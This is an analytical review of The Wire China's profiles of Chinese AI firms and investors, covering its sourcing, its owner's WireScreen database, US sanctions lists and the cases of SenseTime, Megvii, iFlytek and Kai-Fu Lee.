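# The Wire China's profiles of Chinese AI companies, founders and investors

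## The magazine and how it reports on companies

The Wire China is a weekly online magazine about Chinese business and its dealings with the rest of the world. David Barboza, a former Shanghai bureau chief of The New York Times, launched it in April 2020. It has covered artificial intelligence almost from the start. A long article on SenseTime, the facial-recognition company, led the issue of May 31, 2020. Since then the magazine has profiled chatbot makers, chip designers, robot builders and some of the people who fund them. Most of this work is behind a paywall.

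Barboza joined the Times in 1997 and moved to China in 2004, according to *David Barboza*, a biographical page from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego. In 2013 he won a Pulitzer Prize for exposing corruption high in the Chinese government, and he shared in a second one for the paper's coverage of Apple. For the first prize, he used corporate records and filings to trace the hidden wealth around Wen Jiabao, then China's premier. According to WireScreen's *About Us*, none of the information was classified, but it was scattered over thousands of pages that nobody had assembled.

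Barboza started the business with money from angel investors and a good part of his own savings. In *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting on China*, an essay for Nieman Reports, he wondered why newspapers throw away their reporters' notes and documents. He wanted to keep them, build a database around them, and sell access to researchers and companies, which might in time pay for the journalism. The parent company, The Wire Digital, later raised $15 million in venture capital in a November 2022 round led by Sequoia Capital, according to Preqin's *The Wire China*, an entry in a directory of private investment. The Wire China's *About Us* lists subscriptions at $25 a month or $249 a year for 45 issues but gives no subscriber numbers, so an outsider can't tell whether the magazine covers its own costs.

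### What the reporting rests on

The main format is the cover story, a lead article of about 3,000 words. The Wire China asks its writers to do at least 25 interviews, ideally, before they start writing one. It also tells them to visit companies, read government documents and use anonymous sources sparingly.

The magazine's sourcing varies between profiles. For *Banned, But Not Broken* (2020), Hawkins visited SenseTime's Beijing headquarters and had her face altered by the demonstration software in the lobby. In the full text, she quotes about fifteen named people who spoke or wrote to the magazine, including two from SenseTime, and checks their accounts against documents such as MIT's disclosures of donations it received. The investor Kai-Fu Lee declined an interview for Brent Crane's profile of him, *All In* (2025), so Crane relied on former colleagues, policy analysts and Lee's speeches.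 Some of the harshest judgements in that profile come from people who asked to stay anonymous, a kind of sourcing the magazine tries to avoid. They may well be right, but readers can't check what they know or whether they have something against him.

The magazine covers China largely from outside the country. Crane lives in San Diego, and Hawkins, who had spent three years in Beijing, was working in London by the time her article ran. Documents partly make up for that distance, and several of the magazine's other formats consist almost entirely of them.

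The Wire China's *Who's Who* of the AI industry is a directory of short biographies. The staff drew on corporate documents, government statements, scholarly articles and media reports, and four outside specialists commented on the result. Interviews do not appear among the sources. These sources are adequate for establishing a person's degree or job title, but weaker for establishing what a company can do. On that subject, the entries sometimes rely only on the company's own claims, such as iFlytek's that it had beaten ChatGPT in Chinese.

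The China Files leave out most of the storytelling. Each is a dated list of at least 100 links about one company, including registrations, public filings, patents, academic papers, court documents and social media posts. The file on SenseTime runs from 2016 to February 2021. The staff also draw on the magazine's in-house archive to add relevant documents that reporters have gathered.

The Wire China publishes data graphics under the title "The Big Picture", and many of them are in effect company profiles. Noah Berman profiled GoLaxy, an AI company that denies helping Chinese government propaganda, by examining its investors, which include a state supercomputer maker and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Wire China's *SenseTime attempts a comeback* (2025), the newsletter for that issue, said he had found wider government ties than earlier reports had. Shareholdings of this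 kind are much better evidence of who has money in a company than of who controls it.

Each weekly interview relies on one person's knowledge. Guests on AI have included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Jeremy Daum, who discussed how Beijing regulates the technology. Court reporting is rarer but more reliable, because opposing lawyers have had a chance to challenge the evidence. Personal Learnings' *The Wire China*, a reader's index of the newsletters with machine-written summaries, lists a February 2026 cover story by Eliot Chen from the San Francisco trial of Ding Linwei. Ding, a Google engineer, was convicted of stealing trade secrets while secretly building a start-up in China.

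In *A Rare Gem*, a 2023 article for the magazine of Hong Kong's press club, Scott praised The Wire China for digging into history and context rather than chasing clicks. The Wire China prints corrections at the foot of its articles. The editors made a substantial correction to the Lee profile, removing a paragraph about where his company's language model came from.

### The database next door

The WireScreen database grew out of Barboza's plan. He founded it in 2019 with Lynn Zhang, who had worked in private equity, and is its chief executive. The Wire Digital owns both WireScreen and the magazine. WireScreen lists Sequoia and Harpoon Ventures among its backers.

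WireScreen sells the ability to trace ownership through layers of shareholders. For example, if a city finance bureau owns 40 percent of an investment fund that owns 10 percent of an AI company, the bureau has a 4 percent economic interest in the company, but the company's share register shows only the fund. Real chains can run through several layers of partnerships, and tracing them by hand takes months. Crane used WireScreen to identify government bodies among the investors in Lee's venture firm.

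WireScreen's customers are mostly people who have to decide whether a Chinese company is safe to deal with. WireScreen says it serves national security staff in major US federal agencies, defense contractors checking their suppliers, and multinationals that must comply with sanctions and export controls. Sequoia Capital says WireScreen also serves law enforcement. The advisory board includes a former CIA associate deputy director for analysis, a former acting assistant secretary of defense, a former head of cybersecurity at the US agency that protects critical infrastructure, and David Shullman, the US government's National Intelligence Officer for China.

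A good story about hidden ownership also advertises WireScreen's database. WireScreen used one this way after the magazine and The New York Times revealed that the jailed financier Xiao Jianhua had secretly joined Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in business deals. Its press announcement, *New York Times and Wire China Expose Secret Criminal Investor*, said that the database had helped and that it does in seconds what once took Barboza months, and offered interviews with Barboza and two of the magazine's reporters. In August 2026, WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) in turn took the magazine's AI directory and added ownership research to it.

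Restrictions also help WireScreen's business, because every new listing gives compliance departments another reason to subscribe. Its *Global Intelligence Platform* advertises profiles of hundreds of companies on US sanctions lists. Sequoia invested in The Wire Digital before splitting from its China arm in 2023. That arm, now the separate firm HongShan, holds stakes in four of the five AI model companies in *Built and Owned*.

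The Wire Digital's *Conflict of Interest Statement* (June 10, 2024) describes the magazine and WireScreen as divisions with separate employees and management. The magazine's editors are Tom Mitchell, formerly of the Financial Times, and Andrew Peaple, formerly of The Wall Street Journal. They and their reporters do not know who WireScreen's customers are, and WireScreen's employees have no say over coverage. Writers may report on anyone, including The Wire Digital's own investors.

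Those rules are sensible protection against a customer or salesman pressuring an editor, but they can't do much about an owner that profits from the subject itself. (The Jack Ma announcement, with its joint offer of interviews, is undated, so it may be older than the statement.) The owner's interest seems unlikely to lead to invented shareholdings, since WireScreen says it can trace every link to a document and much of the record is public. It is more likely to affect which companies get a profile, and how much of the profile covers a state fund with a small stake instead of whether the product works.

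### The AI profiles

The table lists the main articles on Chinese AI companies and people. A dash means that the newsletters and summaries name no author.

| Date | Subject | Article | Author | Free to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2020 | SenseTime | *Banned, But Not Broken*, cover story | Amy Hawkins | In full |
| June 9, 2024 | iFlytek | *Teacher's Pet*, cover story | Matt Dagher-Margosian, Eliot Chen | Summary |
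| January 19, 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | *All In*, cover story | Brent Crane | In full |
| February 9, 2025 | 52 leading figures | Who's Who, cover story | — | In full |
| February 16, 2025 | Zhipu | Data graphics | — | Summary |
| February 23, 2025 | DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it | Data graphics | — | Summary |
| March 30, 2025 | Baidu | Cover story | — | Summary |
| March 30, 2025 | Baichuan | Data graphics | — | Summary |
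| June 8, 2025 | StepFun | Company profile | — | Summary |
| July 20, 2025 | MiniMax | Company profile | — | Summary |
| July 27, 2025 | Unitree (robots) | Company profile | — | Summary |
| August 10, 2025 | SenseTime | *Better Luck Next Time* | Rachel Cheung | Summary |
| August 10, 2025 | GoLaxy | Data graphics | Noah Berman | Summary |
| September 14, 2025 | Cambricon (chips) | Company profile | — | Summary |
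| September 28, 2025 | Moonshot | Company profile | — | Summary |
| January 14, 2026 | Manus | News analysis | Noah Berman, Eliot Chen, Rachel Cheung | Summary |

The summaries come from The Wire China's free Sunday newsletter. The June 9, 2024 issue, for example, has a paragraph on the iFlytek story. Personal Learnings gives the dates for Zhipu, DeepSeek, Baidu, Baichuan, StepFun, MiniMax, Unitree, Cambricon, Moonshot and Manus. The normal web pages for the first SenseTime story and the Lee profile show non-subscribers only the opening, but complete copies of both are elsewhere on the magazine's site. The magazine has also had a free podcast since January 31, 2026, in which Peaple talks to reporters about their stories.

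### What the American restrictions forbid

Many of these profiles center on whether Washington has "blacklisted" a company, a word that covers several different measures. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime in 2019, followed by the Treasury in 2021 and the Pentagon in January 2025.

Under the Commerce Department's Entity List, which dates from 1997, exporters need a license to send a listed company American goods or technology, and the department can refuse. The legal test for listing a company is whether it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. In 2020, as The Wire China explained in the SenseTime story, Americans could still invest in a listed company and buy its products. Goods made abroad were also exempt if American content came to less than 25 percent of their value, which mattered because US chip designers have much of their manufacturing done in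 Taiwan.

The reach of the list has been in dispute since. In September 2025 the Commerce Department made it apply automatically to any company at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended that rule for a year in November. While the rule applies, exporters have to know who owns their customers, which is the information WireScreen sells. The magazine mapped the likely effect on Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC two months before the rule came out, and published an explainer the day after. The rule was major news, but few stories fit the commercial interest of the magazine's owner so closely.

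Americans may not buy the securities of companies on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial complex companies, but they may trade goods with those companies if no other rule forbids it. Investors from other countries may still buy the securities. SenseTime was added to the list the day it was due to price its shares for a Hong Kong listing, and it still raised the money, as the South China Morning Post reported in *SenseTime defied US sanction to raise capital in Hong Kong*. The Wire China confuses this list with the Commerce Department's Entity List in its profile of Lee, where it writes that the Treasury put Megvii, another facial-recognition company, on its "entity list".

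The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list after a clause in a defense law, directly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing. Since June 30, 2026, the department may not sign contracts with listed companies, and a wider ban on buying their products through third parties is due a year later. A listing does not in itself block exports or investment, but it can damage a company's reputation more than the purchasing limits suggest. The June 2026 update brought the list to 188 companies, and WireScreen counts Alibaba and Baidu among the additions.

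The last restriction, a Treasury rule that took effect on January 2, 2025, depends on what a Chinese company is building, not on whether it appears on a list. When it took effect, the rule barred Americans from investing in companies whose AI was meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train (10^25 operations for most). For some smaller systems, investors only had to notify the Treasury, and shares already traded on a stock exchange were generally exempt. That left a fair amount of Chinese AI legally open to American investment. But Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser and a friend of Lee's, told The Wire China in January 2025 that such investment was "basically verboten" because investors were too nervous to make it.

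## SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek under US sanctions

In October 2019 the Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek on its Entity List over China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority of about 11 million people in the northwestern region of Xinjiang. SenseTime and Megvii sell facial recognition software, and iFlytek sells speech recognition software. Seven months later, Amy Hawkins argued in The Wire China that the listing had done SenseTime little harm. She was right about those seven months, but the company's later years were much harder, though it is difficult to say how much of that was due to US sanctions.

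### SenseTime's origins and backers

SenseTime grew out of the Multimedia Laboratory that Tang Xiao'ou, a computer scientist with a doctorate from MIT, set up at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2001. Hawkins calls the university the City University, but her abbreviation, CUHK, is the Chinese University's. In 2014 the lab's DeepID software won an international competition by identifying faces with 98.5 percent accuracy, which is more accurate than people are. Tang founded SenseTime that year with Xu Li, who had a doctorate from CUHK and became chief executive. Their first $10 million came from IDG, then an American venture capital firm, which later came under Chinese ownership.

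Facial recognition software learns from examples, so a company with more faces to train it on has an advantage. In slides he showed at MIT in February 2018, Tang put the number of faces under study at 300,000 in 2015 and 200 million in 2017. Hawkins attributes that growth partly to a lack of privacy laws that would have slowed the company.

Tang was at MIT to announce that SenseTime would help pay for the school's "Quest for Intelligence", a program of AI research. The money supported 27 projects involving about 50 faculty members. MIT never announced the size of the pledge, but it was probably under $25 million, judging by Hawkins's reporting. MIT's disclosures to the US government show three gifts in 2018, totaling $8.5 million, from the foundation that SenseTime used. A person familiar with the matter put a fourth gift, in 2019, at between $1 million and $4 million, and an MIT spokesperson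 said the four gifts came to more than half of the pledge. After the listing, MIT said it would review the relationship but would not return the money. Its associate provost, Richard Lester, said the faculty had chosen the projects, would publish the results and owed SenseTime no rights to them.

SenseTime had investors from both the United States and China. Qualcomm, the American chip designer, held shares in the company and had a joint venture with it. Fidelity, Silver Lake and the hedge fund Tiger Global were also shareholders. Early Chinese investors included the state-owned Bank of China and CICC, a state investment bank. Alibaba led a $600 million round in 2018, and SoftBank of Japan joined a $1 billion round that September. China's science ministry also named SenseTime to its "National Team" of AI companies, alongside Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

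American funds stood to lose money if sanctions on SenseTime worked, which made the company awkward for Washington to deal with. None of this shows that the Chinese state ran SenseTime.

### The evidence on Xinjiang

The best-documented connection to Xinjiang is through SenseNets, a joint venture between SenseTime and NetPosa, a video-processing company. SenseTime owned 49 percent until 2018, when it sold its stake "out of business considerations," according to a spokesperson. Victor Gevers, a Dutch hacker who looks for privacy breaches, later found that SenseNets had left a database open on the internet for months. It held location-tracking records on more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, each tagged by ethnicity. Uyghurs made up 28 percent, or roughly 730,000.

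*Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, a December 2021 press release from the U.S. Department of the Treasury, puts the number of people SenseNets had tracked in Xinjiang at over 2.5 million. The release gives no source for the figure, which is close enough to Gevers's that it may come from his discovery. It names NetPosa as SenseNets' owner and does not mention SenseTime, which had left the venture three years earlier.

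The leak shows that a company SenseTime had half-owned was tracking people in Xinjiang on a huge scale. It doesn't show how much of this happened while SenseTime was a shareholder, or whether the tracking relied on SenseTime's software. SenseTime also left a second joint venture, with Tangli Technology. That venture looks worse for SenseTime in one respect, because Hawkins reports that Tangli provided data analysis and surveillance for the police in Xinjiang.

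SenseTime told Hawkins that its technology had "never been applied for any unethical practices" and that it did no business with security forces in Xinjiang. The company had acknowledged to The New Yorker in 2018 that it worked with Chinese police, and a month before the listing Xu told Bloomberg News that police were buying its technology through third parties. Because of such indirect sales, SenseTime could truthfully deny doing business with security forces in Xinjiang even if they used its technology.

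Hawkins also cites IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance, which found at least eight Chinese police projects that had asked for equipment to detect Uyghurs. The only link to SenseTime there is that it used similar servers. More direct evidence came in December 2021, a year and a half after her story, when the Treasury listed SenseTime and cited patent applications in which a subsidiary had highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. The applications show what the subsidiary could do and thought worth advertising, but not that it sold the technology.

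### How SenseTime kept going

The Commerce Department's rule is harsh as written. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including SenseTime. Hawkins describes the other seven companies as smaller than SenseTime, but they included Hikvision and Dahua, two of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras. The rule accused the companies of enabling abuses without saying what any one of them had done. For most goods, the department would refuse a license by default.

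Hawkins found several reasons why SenseTime could keep operating despite the listing. The company had expected it and stockpiled hardware. Xu Bing, a board member, called the reserve "sufficient", but the company wouldn't say how long it would last. Paul Triolo, then an analyst at Eurasia Group, believed that some listed companies were buying American chips from unofficial resellers abroad. Some goods were also exempt from the rule because they contained too little American content.

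That last exemption depends on how much of a chip's value is American. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip that sells for $1,000. If the American content that counts under the rule is worth $200, its share is 20 percent, and the seller can ship the chip to SenseTime without a license. If it is worth $300, the share is 30 percent, and the seller needs one. The same chip shipped from the United States needs a license whatever the percentage. Whether chips made in Taiwan for Nvidia and others need a license therefore depends largely on how the seller values the American content. Doug Fuller of the City University of Hong Kong told Hawkins that this was a "very large loophole".

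She groups these routes together as holes in the blacklist, but they differ legally. Using up a stockpile and selling a product that falls below the threshold are both legal, but resale usually isn't. The Bureau's rule covers any transaction in which a listed company is the buyer or the end user, including a transfer inside China, so a middleman who knowingly sold SenseTime a covered chip without a license would be breaking it. Illegal resale is an enforcement problem that more inspectors might fix, but fixing the 25 percent threshold would require rewriting the rule.

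The evidence for resale and for use of the 25 percent exemption is also thin. It consists of what informed people say they believe. The story includes no invoices or shipment records, and Nvidia and Qualcomm declined to comment.

Her account of the investors is better supported. The listing did not require them to sell their stakes, and in May 2020 PitchBook, a database of private companies, still showed Silver Lake, Qualcomm, Tiger Global and Fidelity as shareholders. Only Fidelity commented, saying SenseTime had assured it of "strict compliance procedures".

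Sales are also a poor measure of whether the listing "worked". The Bureau said its purpose was to keep American goods from being used against US foreign policy, in this case in the surveillance and detention of Uyghurs. Shrinking SenseTime was not the stated aim. A company could lose half its sales while police cameras kept running on American chips, or it could switch to Chinese chips and thrive. Hawkins's sources also measured success differently. Nicole Morgret of the Uyghur Human Rights Project called the sanctions "a major step". Otkur Arslan, a Uyghur activist in the Netherlands, called them "symbolic at best" and had seen no improvement in Xinjiang.

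### SenseTime's revenue after the listing

The story's weakest part is its financial evidence. Hawkins cites PitchBook's figure of about $750 million for SenseTime's 2019 revenue and treats the increase over 2018 as a sign that the blacklist had not hurt the company. But the listing took effect on October 9, so it covered less than a quarter of that year.

The figure was also far too high. SenseTime was private in 2020 and published no accounts, so PitchBook's number was an estimate. The audited accounts in SenseTime's 2021 listing prospectus show 2019 revenue of 3.03 billion yuan, or roughly $440 million. Hawkins was still right that sales had risen steeply, since they grew 63 percent that year. Growth fell to 14 percent in 2020, the first full year under the US sanctions, but that was also the first year of the pandemic, and the two effects are hard to separate.

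Her comparison with Huawei has held up less well. Huawei's revenue grew by 18 percent in 2019 despite the company being added to the Entity List in May. But two weeks before her story appeared, the Commerce Department began to extend its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, which largely closed the route through Taiwan. With these wider controls, the Entity List could do serious damage, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

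The US tightened its restrictions on SenseTime in stages, and on December 10, 2021, the Treasury added the company to the investment list, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021). This ended American investors' freedom to buy its shares, which part of Hawkins's argument had relied on. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share sale, then relaunched it within days without American buyers. It raised about $740 million and began trading on December 30. Cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before a sale opens, took more than half of the shares, and many of the most prominent were Chinese state-backed funds. Washington had not stopped the sale, but it had helped to replace American shareholders with Chinese state ones. That was an odd result for a policy meant to separate American money from the Chinese security state without strengthening that state's hold on the company.

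In October 2022 the Commerce Department added a "footnote 4" designation to the Entity List entries for SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, which extended the license requirement to some foreign-made goods. After that, an advanced chip made abroad could require a license for sale to these companies even if controlled US content made up no more than 25 percent of its value.

SenseTime's revenue reached 4.70 billion yuan in 2021, then fell to 3.81 billion in 2022 and 3.41 billion in 2023. It recovered to 3.77 billion in 2024, though the company still lost 4.3 billion that year, and rose 36 percent from a year earlier in the first half of 2025. By then SenseTime's business had largely changed, and generative AI, which produces text and images, had supplied more than 60 percent of its 2024 revenue. The Wire China covered the company again in August 2025, in a story its newsletter headlined as an attempted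 comeback.

Troubles other than sanctions may have contributed to the fall in business after 2021. In November 2021, before the Treasury acted, the Chinese publisher Caixin found that the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu were struggling to meet the market's expectations. Biometric Update's *China's biometrics sector faces interesting hurdles but it's not slowing soon* summarized the findings, which included investors' doubts about AI and a worry that capital would run short. Chinese cities, which bought much of this software, also cut spending in the years that followed. All four companies were on the Entity List, so comparing them can't separate the effect of sanctions from that of a poor market.

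### Megvii's failed listings

Megvii shows more clearly what the 2019 sanctions listing could do, because the listing came during the company's share sale. Founded in Beijing in 2011, Megvii is best known for Face++, a facial-recognition platform that other companies build into their products. It applied to list in Hong Kong in August 2019. According to Fortune's *Term Sheet Tuesday August 27* (2019), investors had valued it at about $4 billion in May, when it raised $750 million. Alibaba owned 14 percent, and its affiliate Ant Financial owned about 15 percent.

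Megvii's revenue tripled to 949 million yuan in the first half of 2019, according to KrASIA's *After aborted Hong Kong IPO, AI unicorn Megvii shifts to Shanghai's Star*, though its net loss grew to 5.2 billion yuan. Two months after Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong, the US added it to the Entity List. The designation raised concerns about the company's supply chain and the share sale, Lin writes in *How is Megvii doubling down listing groundwork*. The application lapsed after six months, and Megvii never filed the updated accounts needed to revive it.

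Megvii then applied to list in Shanghai, but withdrew the application in November 2024 without ever selling shares. SenseTime had not yet applied to list when the Commerce Department acted, and had two years to prepare. The same measure therefore seems to have hurt Megvii much more, although political unrest in Hong Kong had already led Alibaba to postpone its own share sale there that summer.

The Wire China does not appear to have published a profile of Megvii. Two of its articles that mention the company, published three weeks apart in early 2025, give conflicting accounts. The profile of Kai-Fu Lee, an early investor through his venture firm, says Megvii is now worth $30 billion. It also says the Treasury put the company on an "entity list" in 2021 and has since removed it. The directory of AI leaders gives a 2019 valuation of $4 billion and says the Commerce Department listed Megvii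 that year, with further restrictions in 2022. It marks the company with a no-entry sign to show that it was still under sanctions.

US government records support the directory. They also suggest how the profile went wrong.

| US list | SenseTime | Megvii | iFlytek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's Entity List | October 2019 | October 2019 | October 2019 |
| Treasury investment list | December 10, 2021 | December 16, 2021 | Not listed |
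| Pentagon's Section 1260H list, at January 2025 | Listed | Removed that month | Not listed |

The Treasury did act against Megvii in 2021, but with its own investment list. Its announcement noted that Megvii was also on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The removal came from the Pentagon on January 7, 2025, when the Department of Defense (2025) published a new list of Chinese military companies and dropped Megvii without giving a reason. Megvii had been on that list for only a year, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DOD's list*. The Lee profile came out twelve days after the removal. The magazine had probably seen news of the Pentagon's decision and attached it to the wrong list. Neither the Treasury's announcement nor the Pentagon's notice removes Megvii from the Entity List, and the Pentagon cannot do so alone, because the Commerce Department's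 rule requires the unanimous agreement of a committee of several departments.

A reader who believed the profile could wrongly conclude that selling American chips to Megvii no longer required a license, and might act on that.

The $30 billion valuation has no visible support. Megvii sought about $925 million for at least 10 percent of its shares in its Shanghai application, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics giant Megvii approved for $925M IPO on Shanghai Star exchange*. That implies a value of at most $9.3 billion. Perhaps someone mistook yuan for dollars, since 30 billion yuan was about $4.1 billion in January 2025, close to the 2019 valuation. The magazine later corrected another point in the Lee profile but left the Megvii passage unchanged.

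The profile also makes the case against Megvii look more settled than it was. It quotes a Treasury official's remark about companies cooperating in repression as if it referred only to Megvii, but he was describing Chinese surveillance and defense companies in general. The Treasury specifically accused a Megvii subsidiary of developing software that could recognize a person as Uyghur and automatically alert the authorities. Megvii denied helping to repress Uyghurs, and the Treasury's announcement cites no documents. Human Rights Watch had earlier linked Megvii's Face++ to a police data platform in Xinjiang, but it corrected its account in June 2019, which led the South China Morning Post to substantially rewrite *Why one of China's largest facial recognition companies faces a US ban* (2019). The Commerce Department listed Megvii four months later and did not say what evidence it was relying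 on.

### iFlytek and the tutoring ban

Americans who have heard of iFlytek probably know it from the same 2019 listing. *Teacher's Pet*, the June 2024 cover story by Matt Dagher-Margosian and Eliot Chen, argues that the company's "core business is actually education" and that it has become a leading player in Beijing's plan to remake Chinese schooling, according to The Wire China's newsletter.

The Wire China opens its article with Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's chairman, launching the T10, a tablet for students, on a stage in Beijing on July 15, 2021, and remarks that his timing could not have been better. Nine days later the government published rules that barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects. The rules ruined much of a large industry, including most of the tutoring business of New Oriental, one of its best-known companies. Parents still wanted their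 children to pass exams, and a tablet that set exercises and explained mistakes did not count as a tutor. The newsletter goes further and says Beijing replaced private tutoring with AI. The timing alone does not support that claim, because the ban could have created customers for iFlytek without officials planning it.

iFlytek's accounts partly support the claim that education is its core business. Education brought in 7.2 billion of the company's 23.3 billion yuan of revenue in 2024, or about 31 percent, and grew by 30 percent that year, faster than the company as a whole. But more than two thirds of revenue came from elsewhere, including software for developers, consumer gadgets and work for governments, so "core" is somewhat overstated. Besides tablets for parents, the education segment sells teaching and marking systems to schools and local education authorities. Sales of those systems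 depend more on public budgets than on the tutoring ban.

The magazine did not keep using the new description. Eight months after *Teacher's Pet*, its directory introduced iFlytek as a maker of speech recognition tools, "some of which can be used for surveillance", and did not mention education.

A voice-recognition contract with the Xinjiang police could justify a place on the Entity List even if it earned almost nothing, so iFlytek's shift toward schools doesn't rebut the American charge. The shift does help explain how the company withstood the listing. Its revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, and most of it came from customers in China who had no reason to care about an American blacklist. Its profit fell over the same period, from about 820 million yuan to 560 million, as it spent heavily on large language models. It has trained those models on Huawei's chips, much as Matt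 Sheehan, who writes on Chinese technology, had expected. He said in Hawkins's story that he wouldn't bet against China developing "good-enough replacements" for American semiconductors.

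## Kai-Fu Lee and the owners of Chinese AI companies

Kai-Fu Lee, one of Megvii's early investors, has worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google, run a venture capital firm in Beijing and written a best-selling book about China's rise as an AI superpower. In March 2023 he founded 01.AI to build large language models. *All In*, Brent Crane's cover story about him from January 19, 2025, concluded that Lee had sided with China in its contest with the United States, and that China's AI promise had so far been "notably underwhelming". The first conclusion has held up fairly well, but the second was already doubtful when the story came out, a day before DeepSeek released its R1 model.

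### A career between two countries

Lee grew up in Taiwan and Tennessee. He became known for his doctoral work on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, and Apple hired him to turn the technology into products. In 1998 he moved to Beijing as the first director of Microsoft Research Asia, which became China's most prestigious training ground for software engineers. According to WireScreen, 16 of the 52 people in the magazine's directory of AI leaders have worked at Microsoft, including the heads of SenseTime, Megvii and StepFun. Lee left the lab after two years, so he can't have trained many of them himself.

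Google hired Lee in 2005 to run its Chinese business. Microsoft sued, claiming that he had broken his contract, and the companies settled privately. Crane writes that Google failed in China. It effectively gave up there in January 2010, four months after Lee resigned, but its market share had almost doubled between 2006 and 2009, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Kai-Fu Lee*. Crane also credits Lee with a gift for sensing where companies are heading, because Lee left an earlier employer, Silicon Graphics, just before it reported a huge loss. As an executive there, he may simply have known the loss was coming.

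By then Lee was becoming a celebrity on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter. He had about 52 million followers at his peak and often criticized censorship. That changed after Xi Jinping became president in March 2013 and the authorities began to rein in popular accounts. Lee lost the use of his account for three days and went to a dinner in Beijing with Lu Wei, the head of the internet regulator. An unnamed "Chinese technology expert" who knew Lee told The Wire China that Lu had threatened to bring down guests who kept posting about politics, and that Lee was one of the few who listened. Lee confirmed through a spokeswoman that he had attended but denied this description of the meeting.

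The same unnamed expert said the change in tone had made Lee a lot of money. Crane doesn't show that it did. He reports that Lee's venture firm did well, but not when its state investors came in or whether they cared what Lee posted. Lee had another reason to go quiet. In the fall of 2013 he learned he had stage IV lymphoma, and he went to Taiwan for treatment. Crane calls the illness a "convenient, if alarming, excuse to lay low", which seems harsh toward a man with advanced cancer. But Lee stayed away from politics even after he recovered and returned to Beijing in 2015.

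### Sinovation's money

Within three days of leaving Google in 2009, Lee announced that he had raised $115 million for a venture firm, now called Sinovation Ventures. At the time of the profile, the firm managed $3 billion and had more than 400 companies in its portfolio. More than 20 of them had been valued at $1 billion or more.

Many of Sinovation's investors are Chinese government bodies. They are limited partners, which means they supply money and leave the investment decisions to Sinovation. One, the Xiamen Municipal Finance Bureau, put in roughly $68 million, or about 2 percent of what the firm manages. Crane doesn't say how much of the firm's money comes from government bodies in total.

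Crane compares Sinovation with two larger rivals, HongShan, with $56 billion under management, and Qiming Venture Partners, with $9.5 billion. The comparison shows that Sinovation is small, but judging whether Lee is a poor investor would require the returns, which Crane doesn't give for any of the three firms. He relies instead on an anonymous "Chinese-American tech investor in San Francisco", who says Lee is "not considered a tier-one investor". Jimmy Goodrich, a named source who advises the research organization RAND, called the portfolio "a who's who of successful companies in China".

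Another anonymous critic, a Chinese-American partner at a San Francisco venture firm, says everyone sees Lee as "very Chinese". The two critics are described so similarly that they could be the same person.

### Whether Lee picked a side

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that Lee "has picked a side." There is plenty of evidence for this. Lee closed Sinovation's American office in 2018, and in 2021 the firm sold its holdings in about 30 US start-ups, according to The Information, a technology publication. Lee has said he founded 01.AI because Chinese businesses and people would otherwise fall far behind.

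It is less clear how much choice Lee had. *The AI Guru Picks a Side* (2025), The Wire China's newsletter for that issue, describes his "decision" to go all in on China, but also describes him as forced by events to choose. "Forced" seems closer to the truth. Lee gave up his US citizenship in 2011 after Chinese nationalists attacked him online, well before the two countries fell out over AI. By 2025 his firms were in Beijing and American investors were too nervous to put money into Chinese AI.

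Xiao Qiang, who studies the Chinese internet at the University of California, Berkeley, calls Lee "a player in Chinese digital authoritarianism" because Sinovation backed companies that make surveillance technology. Sinovation did invest in Megvii, but first did so in 2013, six years before the US export restrictions. Crane doesn't report whether Sinovation still held shares, or whether Lee had any influence over what Megvii sold to the police.

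### The verdict on Chinese AI

Crane applied the word "underwhelming" mainly to generative AI, in which American companies were ahead. His main evidence was the size of the industry. Glass.AI, a research firm, estimated that China's AI sector was a quarter the size of America's and about the same size as Britain's. Those figures are a poor guide to the quality of the best Chinese models. Crane did not compare any models or mention DeepSeek.

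Lee had once been just as negative. *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) reported that he said in May 2024 that no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough. But that was eight months before the profile, a long time in this field, and other publications had more recent evidence.

On January 4, 2025, Caixin ran interviews with the founders of six leading model start-ups, including Lee. *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (Liu, 2025) reports that the founders thought Chinese models had roughly drawn level with OpenAI's on some measures. Founders who need to raise money have an incentive to say this. The article also reports that the Chinese start-ups were well behind in computing power and funding.

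The better evidence came from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. In late 2024 it called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and reported that a preview of its R1 model had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. This was in ChinaTalk's introduction to its translation of the journalist Lily Yu's interview with Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, which Yu had published that July. DeepSeek was by then charging 1 yuan per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its V2 model, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba had all cut their prices in response.

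Liang estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

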